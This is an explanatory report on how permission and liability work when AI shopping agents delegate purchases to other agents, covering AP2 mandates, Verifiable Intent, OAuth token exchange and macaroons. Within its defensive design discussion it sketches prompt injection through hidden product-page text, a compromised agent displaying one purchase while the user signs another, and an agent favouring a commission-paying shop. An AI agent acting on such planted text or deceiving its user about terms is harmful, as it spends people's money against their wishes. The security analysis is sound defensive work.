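# Authorization and liability when AI agents transact on behalf of other AI agents

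## What happens when one AI agent buys through another

In this report, an AI agent is software that plans and takes actions for someone. By late 2026, those actions include buying things. An agent with a shopping task can pass part of the work, along with some authority to spend, to another agent, which can pass on part of its share in turn. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. It raises old questions about people who act for other people, though most of the actors in the chain are programs.

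Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant, A, to arrange a dinner for friends by Saturday for no more than $600. A delegates the food and drink to B, an agent run by another company, with a limit of $350. B delegates the wine to C, an agent from a third company, with a limit of $120. C finds a shop, orders and pays, and a human courier collects the bottles. Ana is the user, the person who sets the original task and whose money is spent. B and C are sub-agents, meaning AI agents that receive their task and authority from another AI agent. Each of the three agents has a provider, the company that builds or runs it and offers it to users or to other agents.

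C's $120 limit comes out of B's $350, which comes out of Ana's $600. Ana set only the $600 limit and may never have heard of B or C. The wine shop may not know who Ana is.

Delegating the dinner is harder than splitting it into errands, because delegation, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define it, also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, their paper from Google DeepMind, proposes how such transfers ought to work, and current software does little of this. They worry that each agent in a long chain will carry out any request that isn't obviously a problem, and so act as "an unthinking router". Ana's wish for a pleasant dinner could then reach C as only "wine, $120, Saturday".

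### Four questions about one order of wine

When C's order arrives at the shop, there are four things somebody might want to know:

1. Who is acting? Establishing this is authentication.
2. What may that agent do? This is authorization, and here it covers what C may buy, for how much and until when.
3. Does the purchase bind Ana, so that she owes the shop the price?
4. If something goes wrong, who ends up bearing the loss?

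People often confuse identity and permission with liability, partly because the customer in an ordinary shop chooses, pays and takes the consequences. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for merchants, divides "who placed this order?" into three questions: which agent it was, whom it was acting for, and whether that person told it to place the order. The division is useful, but it covers only identity and permission, so a merchant could answer all three questions correctly and still not know whether that person owes it money.

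Suppose C orders $160 of wine, and the shop can prove beyond doubt that the order came from C. The order exceeds the $120 limit that B set for C, but it may not break any of Ana's instructions, because $160 may still fit within B's $350 and A's $600, depending on what else B and A have bought. Ana may have to pay even if C exceeded its limit, since the law sometimes protects a seller who reasonably relied on appearances that the buyer created.

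Now suppose C spends $110, well within its limit, on sweet dessert wine to go with the steaks. Every check passes, and the shop delivers exactly what C ordered. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls such a purchase "authorized, delivered, and wrong", and argues that no existing rule clearly establishes who should bear the loss when the agent's judgment is at fault. Wagman founded an AI company and advocates particular reforms, but the gap is easy to see in Ana's case, because neither better proof of C's identity nor a tighter spending limit would stop C from choosing the wrong wine.

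Conversely, Ana may have to pay even when authentication fails. Suppose C signs in to the shop with a credential that a dozen other agents share, so nobody can tell which of them placed the order. If Ana learns what the wine cost and then serves it to her guests, she will have a hard time arguing that she should not pay for it.

The amount Ana owes the shop may differ from the amount she loses. She might owe $160 and recover some of it from A's provider, or she might owe nothing and still be out of pocket for weeks because the payment went through on Friday and the dispute over it has only just begun.

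The word "agent" adds to the confusion because it already has a legal meaning. In agency law, an agent is a person, human or corporate, who acts for another person, the principal, and whose acts can create rights and duties for that principal. Calling a program an AI agent describes what it does and implies no legal status. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that under existing US law the software cannot bear legal responsibility when problems arise. Any claim that "B is liable to A" therefore has to be a claim about B's provider and A's provider. After Ana, the courier is the only human in this chain and so could be somebody's legal agent, though it is not obvious whose.

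### Keys, signatures and tokens

Technical methods for establishing identity and permission mostly rely on a cryptographic key pair. C's provider generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. C uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, a string of data that matches only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the match, and the check fails if someone changes "$120" to "$720" along the way. In practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so the shop can check C's signatures without being able to forge them.

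That last property matters because, in an older and simpler method, both sides share the same secret key, so everyone who can check a message can also fabricate one. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a prototype in which requests passed through several agents. Each agent signed its own requests with a private key, but a shared key protected the evidence of what authority the chain had inherited. An intermediate agent holding the shared key could alter that authority and produce evidence that passed as valid. In Ana's chain, that would let B change the record of what A had allowed it to do, and neither C nor the shop could detect the change by checking the record with the shared key.

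A signature shows which key signed a message, but not which company or person the key belongs to. For that, the shop needs someone it trusts to vouch for the connection, such as a payment network that keeps a register of agents. The value of that assurance depends on who is at the start of the chain of authority. Birch calls the agent's credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain starts with a shell company.

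A token is a digital credential that its holder presents to a service to show what the holder may do. C's token might carry the terms "wine, up to $120, until Saturday", signed by its issuer. The simplest kind works for whoever holds it, like a cloakroom ticket. Many software services still issue something cruder, an API key, which is a long password for a program. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, points out that an API key gives access to a service without showing who is using it, for what purpose, or whether that user is the one it was issued to. (The article's author is developing a rival to current methods, but this point is not controversial.) *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% give agents an identity of their own.

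Key binding prevents a thief who copies a token from using it. The issuer writes C's public key into the token. When C presents the token, the shop requires a signature on that request, which C can make only with the matching private key. Each request has to include something new, such as a random number from the shop, or the thief could record an old signature and send it again. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what an AI agent may buy or pay for, can be bound to a key in the same way.

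None of this solves the problem of the dessert wine. Otsuka and colleagues argue that proof of an agent's identity doesn't guarantee its behaviour, because an AI model can respond differently to identical requests. And the shop's check will still pass if a thief takes both the token and the private key, or if C's provider lets another program use them.

### Whose agent is it?

How hard these questions are depends largely on who runs the agents. Many products already keep all their agents within one company's system, where a coordinating program starts several helpers and collects their results. If A's provider also ran B and C, it would hold all the logs and keys, and Ana would have one company to complain to.

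The provider might still not know what had happened. The O'Reilly article describes an assistant with access to a customer database that asks a second, internal agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent then works on customer records that no policy gave it access to, which the article calls a ghost permission. If several agents share one account, their actions also look identical in the logs. But a single company can fix these faults, and if it hasn't, Ana still knows where to send the complaint.

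That advantage disappears when different companies run B and C. Tomašev and colleagues examine this kind of chain, in which A has an agreement with B and B has one with C, but A has none with C. The companies may keep different records, at different levels of detail. B may not want A to learn who its supplier is, because A could then go to the supplier directly. The evidence about the wine is therefore split between three places, and the company with the closest relationship to Ana has the least of it.

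One paper proposes that each agent check the one below it and report upwards. If A hires B and B hires C, B verifies C's work, signs a statement about it, and passes that to A with C's own signed statement. A then checks B's work, including whether B did its checking. Liability follows the same chain. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims against B under their agreement, and B claims against C. Builders and subcontractors handle liability in roughly this way, and it seems a sensible starting point. But it depends heavily on B. If B is careless, its reports will be too, and if B profits from hiding something about C, it can easily do so. The paper suggests that an outside body certify B's monitoring, but A then has to trust that body. The chain of claims also breaks if any company in it is insolvent or can't be reached.

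Tomašev and colleagues accept that in a long chain a human user cannot reasonably audit an agent several steps away, and they warn of an "accountability vacuum". They propose "liability firebreaks", which are set points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. At such a point, A would have to accept liability for the wine purchase, whichever agent made it, or go back to Ana before involving B. Since A is a program with no assets, its provider would have to take on that liability. The paper leaves open whether providers would accept such terms for a $120 wine order, let alone for anything larger.

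*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for a system to settle obligations between agents, gives a harsher example from freight. A coordinating agent delegates sourcing to a broker agent, which delegates booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent reserves a port slot at fees above the coordinator's ceiling. Once the carrier holds the slot, the reservation is practically impossible to undo, and the payment settles. The chain has no merchant of record (the business that formally makes the sale and handles refunds) and no route for a dispute. The proposed system is meant to fill this gap, so the paper may overstate how wide it is. Still, the example doesn't require an unusual malfunction, only that the third agent in the chain agrees to a price it should have refused.

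The wine shop may run its own AI agent, which answers C's enquiries, proposes substitutes and haggles. This agent is outside Ana's chain and gets its authority from the shop, so the $120 is relevant to it only as a hint of how much the shop might get. Wagman imagines an AI travel agent accepting a counteroffer from an airline's agent that drops the checked bags without saying so. The user's agent has made a poor bargain with an agent working for the other side, but nobody has exceeded a limit. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

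A sub-agent is not always easy to tell from a seller's agent. If B's company were a caterer that bought wine for itself and sold Ana a finished dinner, the $350 would be a price, and the caterer would be responsible for dealing with C. In the example, B and C buy *for* Ana, with her money. The messages between the agents might look much the same in both cases, so someone reading the logs afterwards would need to know what the companies had agreed.

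### Where practice stood in late 2026

Consumer agents can now pay for things, and many people use them. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions across Europe in July, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants taking part.

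In most cases, a human still approves the purchase. Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but it needs separate approval for each purchase, even from a shop the user has already connected, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, also asks for approval of every purchase, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the company expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set. Constantin also reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

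There is much less to describe for chains of independent agents. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the available standards in April 2026 and found authentication the most mature part. Authorization worked partially in simple cases, but they judged it "completely unaddressed" for chains of several steps. The prototype that Donno and colleagues tested in November rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, but it had no mechanism to ensure that each grant gave no more authority than the one before, which is what is supposed to keep C at $120. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments by card for comment. In late November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) described rival AI companies as still working together on common protocols for agents.

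Human approval, the safeguard that today's products rely on, also works poorly in these chains. It works when the agent doing the shopping is the one on Ana's phone, because that agent can ask her directly, but C cannot. If the shop runs out of the red and offers something else at $118, C's question has to pass through B and A, two companies' systems, before Ana can answer it, and she has to rely on whatever description they pass along.

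## Recording what the user allows the first agent to buy

Ana has to allow A to spend her money before it does so, and the wine shop and her bank need a record of what she allowed that they can check without phoning her. The simplest record covers one purchase she has just reviewed. A record can also set conditions for purchases A has not found yet, which is more useful but much harder to get right.

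### Approving each purchase

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet records the user's permission for one purchase at a time. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, as Constantin describes, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payment network issues a payment token only after the approval. In this case, the token is a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the charge goes to the real card behind the stand-in. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, so a thief who breaks into their systems won't find it there.

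OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this as a way to pay that businesses can accept with their existing systems. Their fraud filters may still interfere, because a retailer that tuned them to stop automated checkouts now has to tell a customer's agent from an unwanted bot. OpenAI asks sites to support Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots.

This arrangement lets Ana approve a specific bottle at a specific price, and nobody has to turn her wishes into rules. But she has to be available when the agent asks. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". That is a little unfair, since finding the right wine is most of the work, but the objection holds for concert tickets that sell out while Ana is asleep. Approval also loses much of its value if requests come so often that she stops reading them.

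OpenAI expects that users will later set advance limits on spending, categories of goods or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described a similar plan in June, under which users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use, and choose when it must ask for approval.

When a user sets limits in advance, somebody has to check each later purchase against them. Merchants, card issuers and payment networks don't routinely exchange information about what the user approved, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), and EMVCo's draft framework would give them a way to obtain it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, already sets out in detail how a record of the user's approval could work.

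### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, puts the order together and carries out the purchase.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorize and collects their consent.
- The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
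- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.

One company can fill several of these roles. For instance, A's provider might run both the shopping agent and the trusted surface, as long as it keeps them separate.

It has to keep them apart because the trusted surface must not use a language model. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or message and the model mistakes it for an instruction. A product page for wine could contain hidden text telling agents to order a case. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own. If a language model controlled the approval screen, it could show Ana $120 while she signed for $1,200. Ordinary code, which does the same thing every time, therefore has to display the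 terms and collect her approval. Merchants, credential providers and processors may use language models to communicate, but they too must run their checks in ordinary code.

The user gives permission through two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the payment network. This split is good for privacy because Ana's wallet company doesn't need to know what she buys.

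Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate states conditions, such as a maximum price, and identifies the key of the agent that may use it. A closed mandate applies to one finished order. If Ana is present, she reviews the finished order and signs closed mandates herself, which is close to what a ChatGPT Wallet user does. If she won't be present, she signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies always receive the closed mandates. If Ana was absent, they also receive the open ones, so they can compare the order with her conditions.

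### A $199 pair of shoes

The AP2 documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, at $199. With the user absent at the time of purchase, the process runs like this:

1. The user asks the shopping agent for the shoes. The agent drafts two open mandates and repeats back what it thinks it is supposed to buy. The checkout mandate permits one pair of these shoes from one shop. The payment mandate permits a payment of up to $200 to that shop.
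2. The trusted surface displays the drafts, confirms who the user is, obtains consent and has the mandates signed. Both contain the agent's public key, and both expire after an hour. The user can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart at the shop. The shop returns a signed order listing the shoes, the $199 price, standard shipping and a 30-day returns policy.
4. The agent drafts closed checkout and payment mandates for this order and signs them with its private key.
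5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which makes its own checks and starts the payment.
7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

Hashes link these documents to one another. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed order, so a thief can't use them to pay for something else. Each closed mandate also contains a hash that links it to its open mandate, and the open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate.

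The shop has to verify the signatures, confirm that the hash matches the order it is about to fill, and test that order against every condition in the checkout mandate. If the agent has picked a size 8, the order fails because the size 8 has a different product identifier. It also fails if the agent has added a pair of socks, because the order must match the permitted items exactly. The credential provider verifies the payment mandates in a similar way. It would refuse a payment of $210, or one to a different shop. Any verifier must treat a condition as failed if it doesn't recognise the condition's type. The shop can then ask the user to come back and approve the finished order directly.

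The shop normally doesn't need to see the $200 ceiling, which is in the payment mandate, although a shop that processes its own payments would see it. Hiding the ceiling helps the buyer, because a shop that knew it might charge the full $200. The agent can also hide parts of the checkout mandate. If the user had permitted five shops, the signed mandate would contain a hash of each shop's name instead of the name itself. The agent reveals one name, and the shop confirms that it matches one of the hashes without learning the other four names. The trusted surface can also add dummy hashes so that the shop can't tell how many other shops the user permitted.

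Because of this privacy, the credential provider sees the amount and the payee but not the goods, so AP2 leaves it to the shop to check that the order contains what the user permitted. The shop also profits from the sale. A dishonest or badly programmed shop could skip the check and still get paid, as long as the amount and payee were right. Comparing the signed documents later would reveal the mismatch, but by then the money would have moved.

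The specification still seems to be a draft. For example, it defines the price range in whole cents but illustrates it with a maximum of "100.50", which a strict program would either reject or read as about one dollar.

### Why the dinner is harder than the shoes

AP2's standard condition for goods is a list of acceptable product identifiers. The shoes are an easy example because the user already knows exactly what to buy, and this shop's product identifier includes the size, which makes the size easy to enforce. A more open-ended request, such as "a red wine that goes with steak", has no product identifier to list.

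A could get round this by searching first. It might find four suitable bottles at two shops and ask Ana to sign a mandate that permits any of them, for no more than $120. A could then buy whichever bottle was in stock on Friday. Advance approval seems to work best for purchases like this, where the user has settled nearly everything except the timing. The documentation's examples include buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The concert example leaves more undecided, because somebody has to judge which seats count as close.

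Ana could also leave out the list of bottles and let A buy anything from the two shops for up to $120, since AP2 does not require a mandate to include every type of condition. She would have less to read, but a bottle of gin would pass every check. If the request isn't for a specific product, the merchant can insist that the user come back and confirm.

Developers can also add new types of condition to AP2, provided they give each one a unique name, specify its data fields and supply an exact procedure for evaluating it. For example, a developer could define a "dry red wine" condition that reads a standard field in the shop's order. But verifiers must reject any condition they don't recognise, so if Ana used this one, her purchase would fail at every shop that hadn't adopted it.

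The $120 for wine is only one part of the $600 dinner. Keeping several purchases within a shared total requires AP2's separate rules for budgets and repeated use, which depend on someone tracking the purchases.

### Trusting the first signature

All of these checks start with the signature on the mandate the user approved. The shop can verify that signature mathematically, but it also needs a reason to believe that Ana saw and agreed to the terms. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to give the shop that reason.

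Under the user credential model, an organisation other than the agent company issues a credential to the user in advance. Ana's bank could issue one to the wallet on her phone. When A needs a mandate, it sends a request to the wallet, which shows Ana the terms and signs after she approves. The shop trusts the bank to have made sure that the wallet works this way. Ana can use the same credential with any number of agents, and the shop doesn't need to have heard of them. However, someone first has to issue the credential, Ana needs a wallet that supports it, and shops have to accept the issuer. AP2 leaves the process of issuing credentials to other standards.

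The documentation illustrates such a request with the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The request contains text for the confirmation screen and mandates for the wallet to sign. The shopping agent assembles both, so the wallet has to make sure that they match. Otherwise, a compromised agent could show Ana the rabbit purchase and have her sign for something else.

Under the trusted agent provider model, the shop relies on the company behind the agent. A's provider shows Ana the terms on its trusted surface, gets her consent and signs the mandate with its own key. This model is much easier to launch because nobody has to issue Ana a credential first. But every verifier has to decide which agent providers to trust. With 20 providers and 10,000 shops, that could mean 200,000 decisions, although shops could share a list of approved providers.

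The sample mandates for the gold sneakers are signed with the provider's key. In this case, the mandate that the specification elsewhere calls user-signed is a company's signed assurance that the user agreed. If Ana later denied approving the purchase, the shop's main evidence would come from the company whose agent bought the sneakers, and that company might have reasons to avoid blame. A user credential makes the evidence more independent, though the shop still relies on the issuer's judgment about the wallet. Neither kind of signature proves by itself that Ana read the screen.

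The provider must also keep its signing key out of the agent's reach. Otherwise a malicious web page could trick the agent into approving its own mandates, and the shop couldn't tell them from real ones. The agent's own key needs similar protection. AP2 suggests placing it behind ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing, so the language model can request a signature but can't produce one.

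### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a related design it developed with Google, as draft version 0.1. VI arranges the evidence in layers. Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so a verifier can trace the agent's purchase back to the user and then to the credential provider.

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
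|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's email address, last four digits of the card, and public key of the user's device | 1 year |
| 2, immediate mode | User's device | Final order and payment details | 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | User's device | Conditions on the order and payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | Agent | Final payment details for the network and final order for the merchant, in separate documents | 5 minutes |

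In immediate mode, the user reviews the final order and the agent only forwards it. Mastercard's example is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". The agent has no discretion, so the user's approval doesn't need to include an agent key. In autonomous mode, the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The agent then chooses the products and signs the third layer itself.

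The lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen document. The agent's final authorization lasts just long enough to complete a checkout. The user's conditions have to last longer because the agent may be waiting for a price to fall, but a user could easily forget about a 30-day permission. AP2 recommends making an open mandate as short as the task allows. One hour is enough to buy shoes that are in stock, but it would be too short for Ana if she gave A its instructions on Tuesday and A was still comparing wines on Thursday. AP2 also recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates.

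Verifiable Intent and AP2 overlap considerably. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, describes AP2 as the layer that defines permission and communicates it among the parties. On this account, Verifiable Intent supplies the proof of what the user approved. The division isn't strict, since AP2 has its own signed evidence, but the two designs are compatible. Verifiable Intent can also work with other payment protocols. It always begins with a credential tied to the user's device, whereas AP2 also allows the agent's provider to vouch for the user.

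### Limits that a program can enforce

Verifiable Intent distinguishes conditions that a program can enforce from details that only describe the purchase. A program can check the amount, payee and merchant, and compare an order with a list of permitted items. The product's name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive. In the tennis example, a program could enforce the $300 limit and the choice of shop. But unless the mandate also listed particular products and quantities, an order for a cheap toy racket and $280 worth of balls might pass.

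This division is sensible because two shops may describe the same colour differently, while $300 is the same amount at both. But it tends to leave the parts of a request that people care about most recorded as description.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, introduces Verifiable Intent to address how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked, and nothing more. The design does reasonably well on "nothing more", at least for conditions that a program can check. But the signatures cover only what somebody wrote down, so they may not show whether the agent did what the user asked.

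In AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, using methods that the specification leaves open. The same software that AP2 treats as a potential attacker therefore drafts the terms that limit it, and the main safeguard is the user's reading of the approval screen. Suppose A misunderstands Ana and drafts a mandate for a $110 dessert wine. The screen shows her the name of a French château and a price within her budget. She knows little about wine, assumes that A has chosen sensibly, and approves. Her valid signature proves that she approved the mandate, but not that it matched what she wanted.

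The introduction to the AP2 documentation presents signed proof of intent as a direct answer to agent error and "hallucination", in which a model makes things up. The security analysis makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that the user's conditions keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded" if the model chooses badly. Ana benefits from losing $110 on the wrong wine rather than the whole $600, but the conditions don't ensure that the agent buys the right wine.

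Wagman notes that a signature also can't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Suppose Ana's mandate permits four bottles and one of the shops pays A's provider a commission. A could choose that shop's bottle every time without breaking any condition. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now, but Wagman expects business models to change and argues for enforceable rules on whose interests an agent serves.

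Asking Ana to approve each purchase catches some of these failures. She might notice the word "Sauternes" on the screen and remember that it is sweet. But the screen won't show her the better bottle that A passed over, or the commission. She also has only a few seconds to judge a choice she delegated partly to avoid making.

Wagman proposes a fuller mandate that records the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept, and when the agent must check with them, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Some of this looks feasible. The shop's signed order for the sneakers already includes a returns policy in plain English, and a program could enforce a condition on returns if shops stated their policies in a standard form. A hotel's distance from the beach is also easy to measure. Requests such as "a pleasant evening" are harder, and a list of conditions probably won't fully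 capture what people mean by them. Every extra condition also gives the user more to read before signing, which weakens the user's review, the only safeguard against a badly drafted mandate.

### No place for a second agent

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop industry standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard had contributed. Its Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on the payment specifications. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group covers how users delegate actions to agents and how services recognise those agents. Its chairs at launch came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. By early December 2026, neither group appeared to have published a draft specification, and the latest release of AP2 still seemed to be version 0.2.

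The existing versions of AP2 and Verifiable Intent could record what Ana allows A to do, but neither yet provides a standard way for A to give B part of that permission, or for B to give C part of its share. AP2 acknowledges that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but places this outside the scope of version 0.2. Verifiable Intent describes a chain from credential provider to user to agent, with no further layer for an agent that the first agent appoints.

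Ana's open mandate contains A's public key, so only A can produce a closed mandate that the wine shop will accept. C has found the wine and filled the cart, but it can't produce the closed mandate at checkout because its key doesn't match the one in the open mandate.

Ana could get around this by signing a separate mandate for C, treating it as another of her own shopping agents, but she would have to know that C exists and approve the details herself again. Alternatively, A could give C a copy of its private key. Every check would then pass, but the records would show A buying the wine, and a company Ana has never heard of could use any open mandate she had given A. It would be safer for C to send the shop's signed order back through B to A, which compares it with Ana's conditions and signs the closed mandates. B and C can't alter the order without invalidating the shop's signature, but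 A has to be available for every purchase they find because they can't buy anything themselves.

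## Passing authority from one agent to the next

If A has to sign every purchase, B and C can't buy anything while A is offline. To let them work alone, A has to give B authority that the wine shop and Ana's wallet company will recognise, and B has to do the same for C. There are four main ways to do this.

| How A equips B | Who must be online at the hand-over, besides A and B | What the verifier sees | What a dishonest B could do |
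|---|---|---|---|
| A shares its own credential | Nobody | A, whichever agent is really acting | Anything A could do, in A's name |
| A central server issues a new token | The server | The user, the current agent and perhaps earlier agents | Request too much authority, and get it if the server's rules are lax |
| A adds restrictions to a token it holds | Nobody | The restrictions, but not necessarily who added them | Pass its whole share to anyone, but never more than its share |
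| A signs a further mandate for B | Nobody | Each grant and the key that signed it | Sign a grant larger than its own, which works if the verifier doesn't compare the two |

None of these methods reveals a helper to which B passes no authority. If B asks C to recommend a wine and then places the order itself, only B appears in the records.

Sharing a credential is the easiest method and the worst. If A gives B its password or API key, B's purchases look to the shop like A's, and B can spend the whole $600 instead of $350. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls fixed API keys an antipattern for agents because they are usually long-lived and hard to replace. For similar reasons, it objects to a tool forwarding the access token it received to the next service. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, so this is close to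 a mainstream view among people who build these systems.

### Asking a central server for a new token

OAuth is the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's email without learning the password. The account holder approves the request, and an authorization server gives the app an access token that covers only part of the account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extended this so that a program can swap one token for another.

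Suppose Ana's wallet company runs the authorization server. The hand-overs could then work like this:

1. Ana approves the dinner, and the server issues A a token that names Ana as the subject and A as the actor, the party acting for her.
2. A calls B and presents the token. B sends it to the server, together with a second token that identifies B.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether B may act for Ana. If so, it issues a new token that names B as the current actor and A as an earlier one.
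4. B calls C, and C makes the same kind of exchange.

Decoded, the token that C presents to the wine shop might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://wallet.example",
  "aud": "https://wineshop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "buy-wine",
  "exp": 1796414400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the shop it is for. The `sub` field identifies the subject, Ana. The `scope` field defines what the token permits, and `exp` is its expiry time. The outermost `act` field names the current actor, C, and each `act` field nested inside it names the previous actor, so A is innermost.

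The server can refuse any of these exchanges. Ana's original token could contain a `may_act` field that names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can use it to reject an agent that isn't named.

If C sends the server the token about Ana but nothing that identifies C, the server may issue a token that names only Ana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the shop can't distinguish C from Ana. They allow it, and it can be useful inside a single company, but the token doesn't show that C acted for Ana, which would be the most important evidence if she later complained about the wine.

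The server has to be available at every hand-over and recognise both B and C. That is harder when B and C belong to different companies, each with its own server. For this case, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a further exchange, in which B's server issues a signed grant and C's server accepts it and issues its own token in return. Each server then relies on the other's decisions about who should get a token.

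### Why recording the chain doesn't limit it

The wine shop can read the whole history in C's token, but that history doesn't limit what C can do. The server could have written `buy-anything` in the scope field without changing the three actor fields. Under the standard, a program can request a particular scope, but the server decides what to grant. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they don't require each new token to permit less than the one before it. The scope field also has no standard way to express "$120", since it is a list of words whose meaning each service defines.

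The standard also requires the shop to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the shop no longer accepts orders from B after having trouble with it. If C arrives with a token that shows B in the middle of the chain, the shop must ignore B's involvement when deciding whether to sell the wine. It can still use the record of earlier actors afterwards to work out what happened.

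This makes some sense because the server could have rejected B when B asked for its token. But it assumes the server applies rules the shop would agree with. The arrangement works well inside a company, where one security team sets the policy for everyone, and less well when the shop has its own reasons to distrust an agent.

An exchange also leaves the old token valid, unless the server made it single-use. After C gets its $120 token, A and B still have their own tokens. A dishonest B wouldn't need to trick the server into giving C more, because B could spend the $350 itself. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, notes that the other ways of passing on authority share this problem and offers no fix. Revoking the earlier grants requires a separate mechanism.

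### Adding restrictions that the holder can't remove

A can give B less authority than A has, without contacting a server, if the token allows its holder to add restrictions but not remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple way to do this. A macaroon is a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and the issuing service accepts a request only if every condition holds.

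The method depends on a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key, and the string doesn't reveal the key. In a macaroon, each string becomes the key for the next calculation.

Suppose the wallet company issues a macaroon for Ana's dinner, using a secret key K and a random number that identifies the macaroon:

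```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7391")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 600")    wallet company gives s1 to A
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 350")    A gives s2 to B
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 120")    B gives s3 to C
```

C receives the identifier, the three conditions and the final string, s3, but not s2 or any earlier string. When C tries to pay, the wallet company repeats the calculation from K and checks that the result is s3. Then it tests the payment against all three conditions.

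To delete "amount <= 120", C would need s2 to match the shorter list, but it has only s3 and can't run HMAC backwards to recover s2. If C changes 120 to 720, the wallet company will calculate a different final string, which C can't work out. C can add "amount <= 900" by using s3 as the next key, but this achieves nothing because the payment still has to satisfy the other three conditions.

So agents can only narrow a macaroon's authority when they add to it. Because only the wallet company has K, this avoids the weakness in the prototype by Donno and colleagues, where an intermediate agent had the shared key and could rewrite the authority it had inherited.

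The same secrecy causes the main disadvantage of macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, since anyone with K could also change the conditions. The wine shop would have to send C's macaroon to the wallet company and wait for an answer. That may be acceptable for checking the amount, because a shop has to contact a payment company anyway. It is awkward for checking the goods, which the wallet company doesn't see under AP2.

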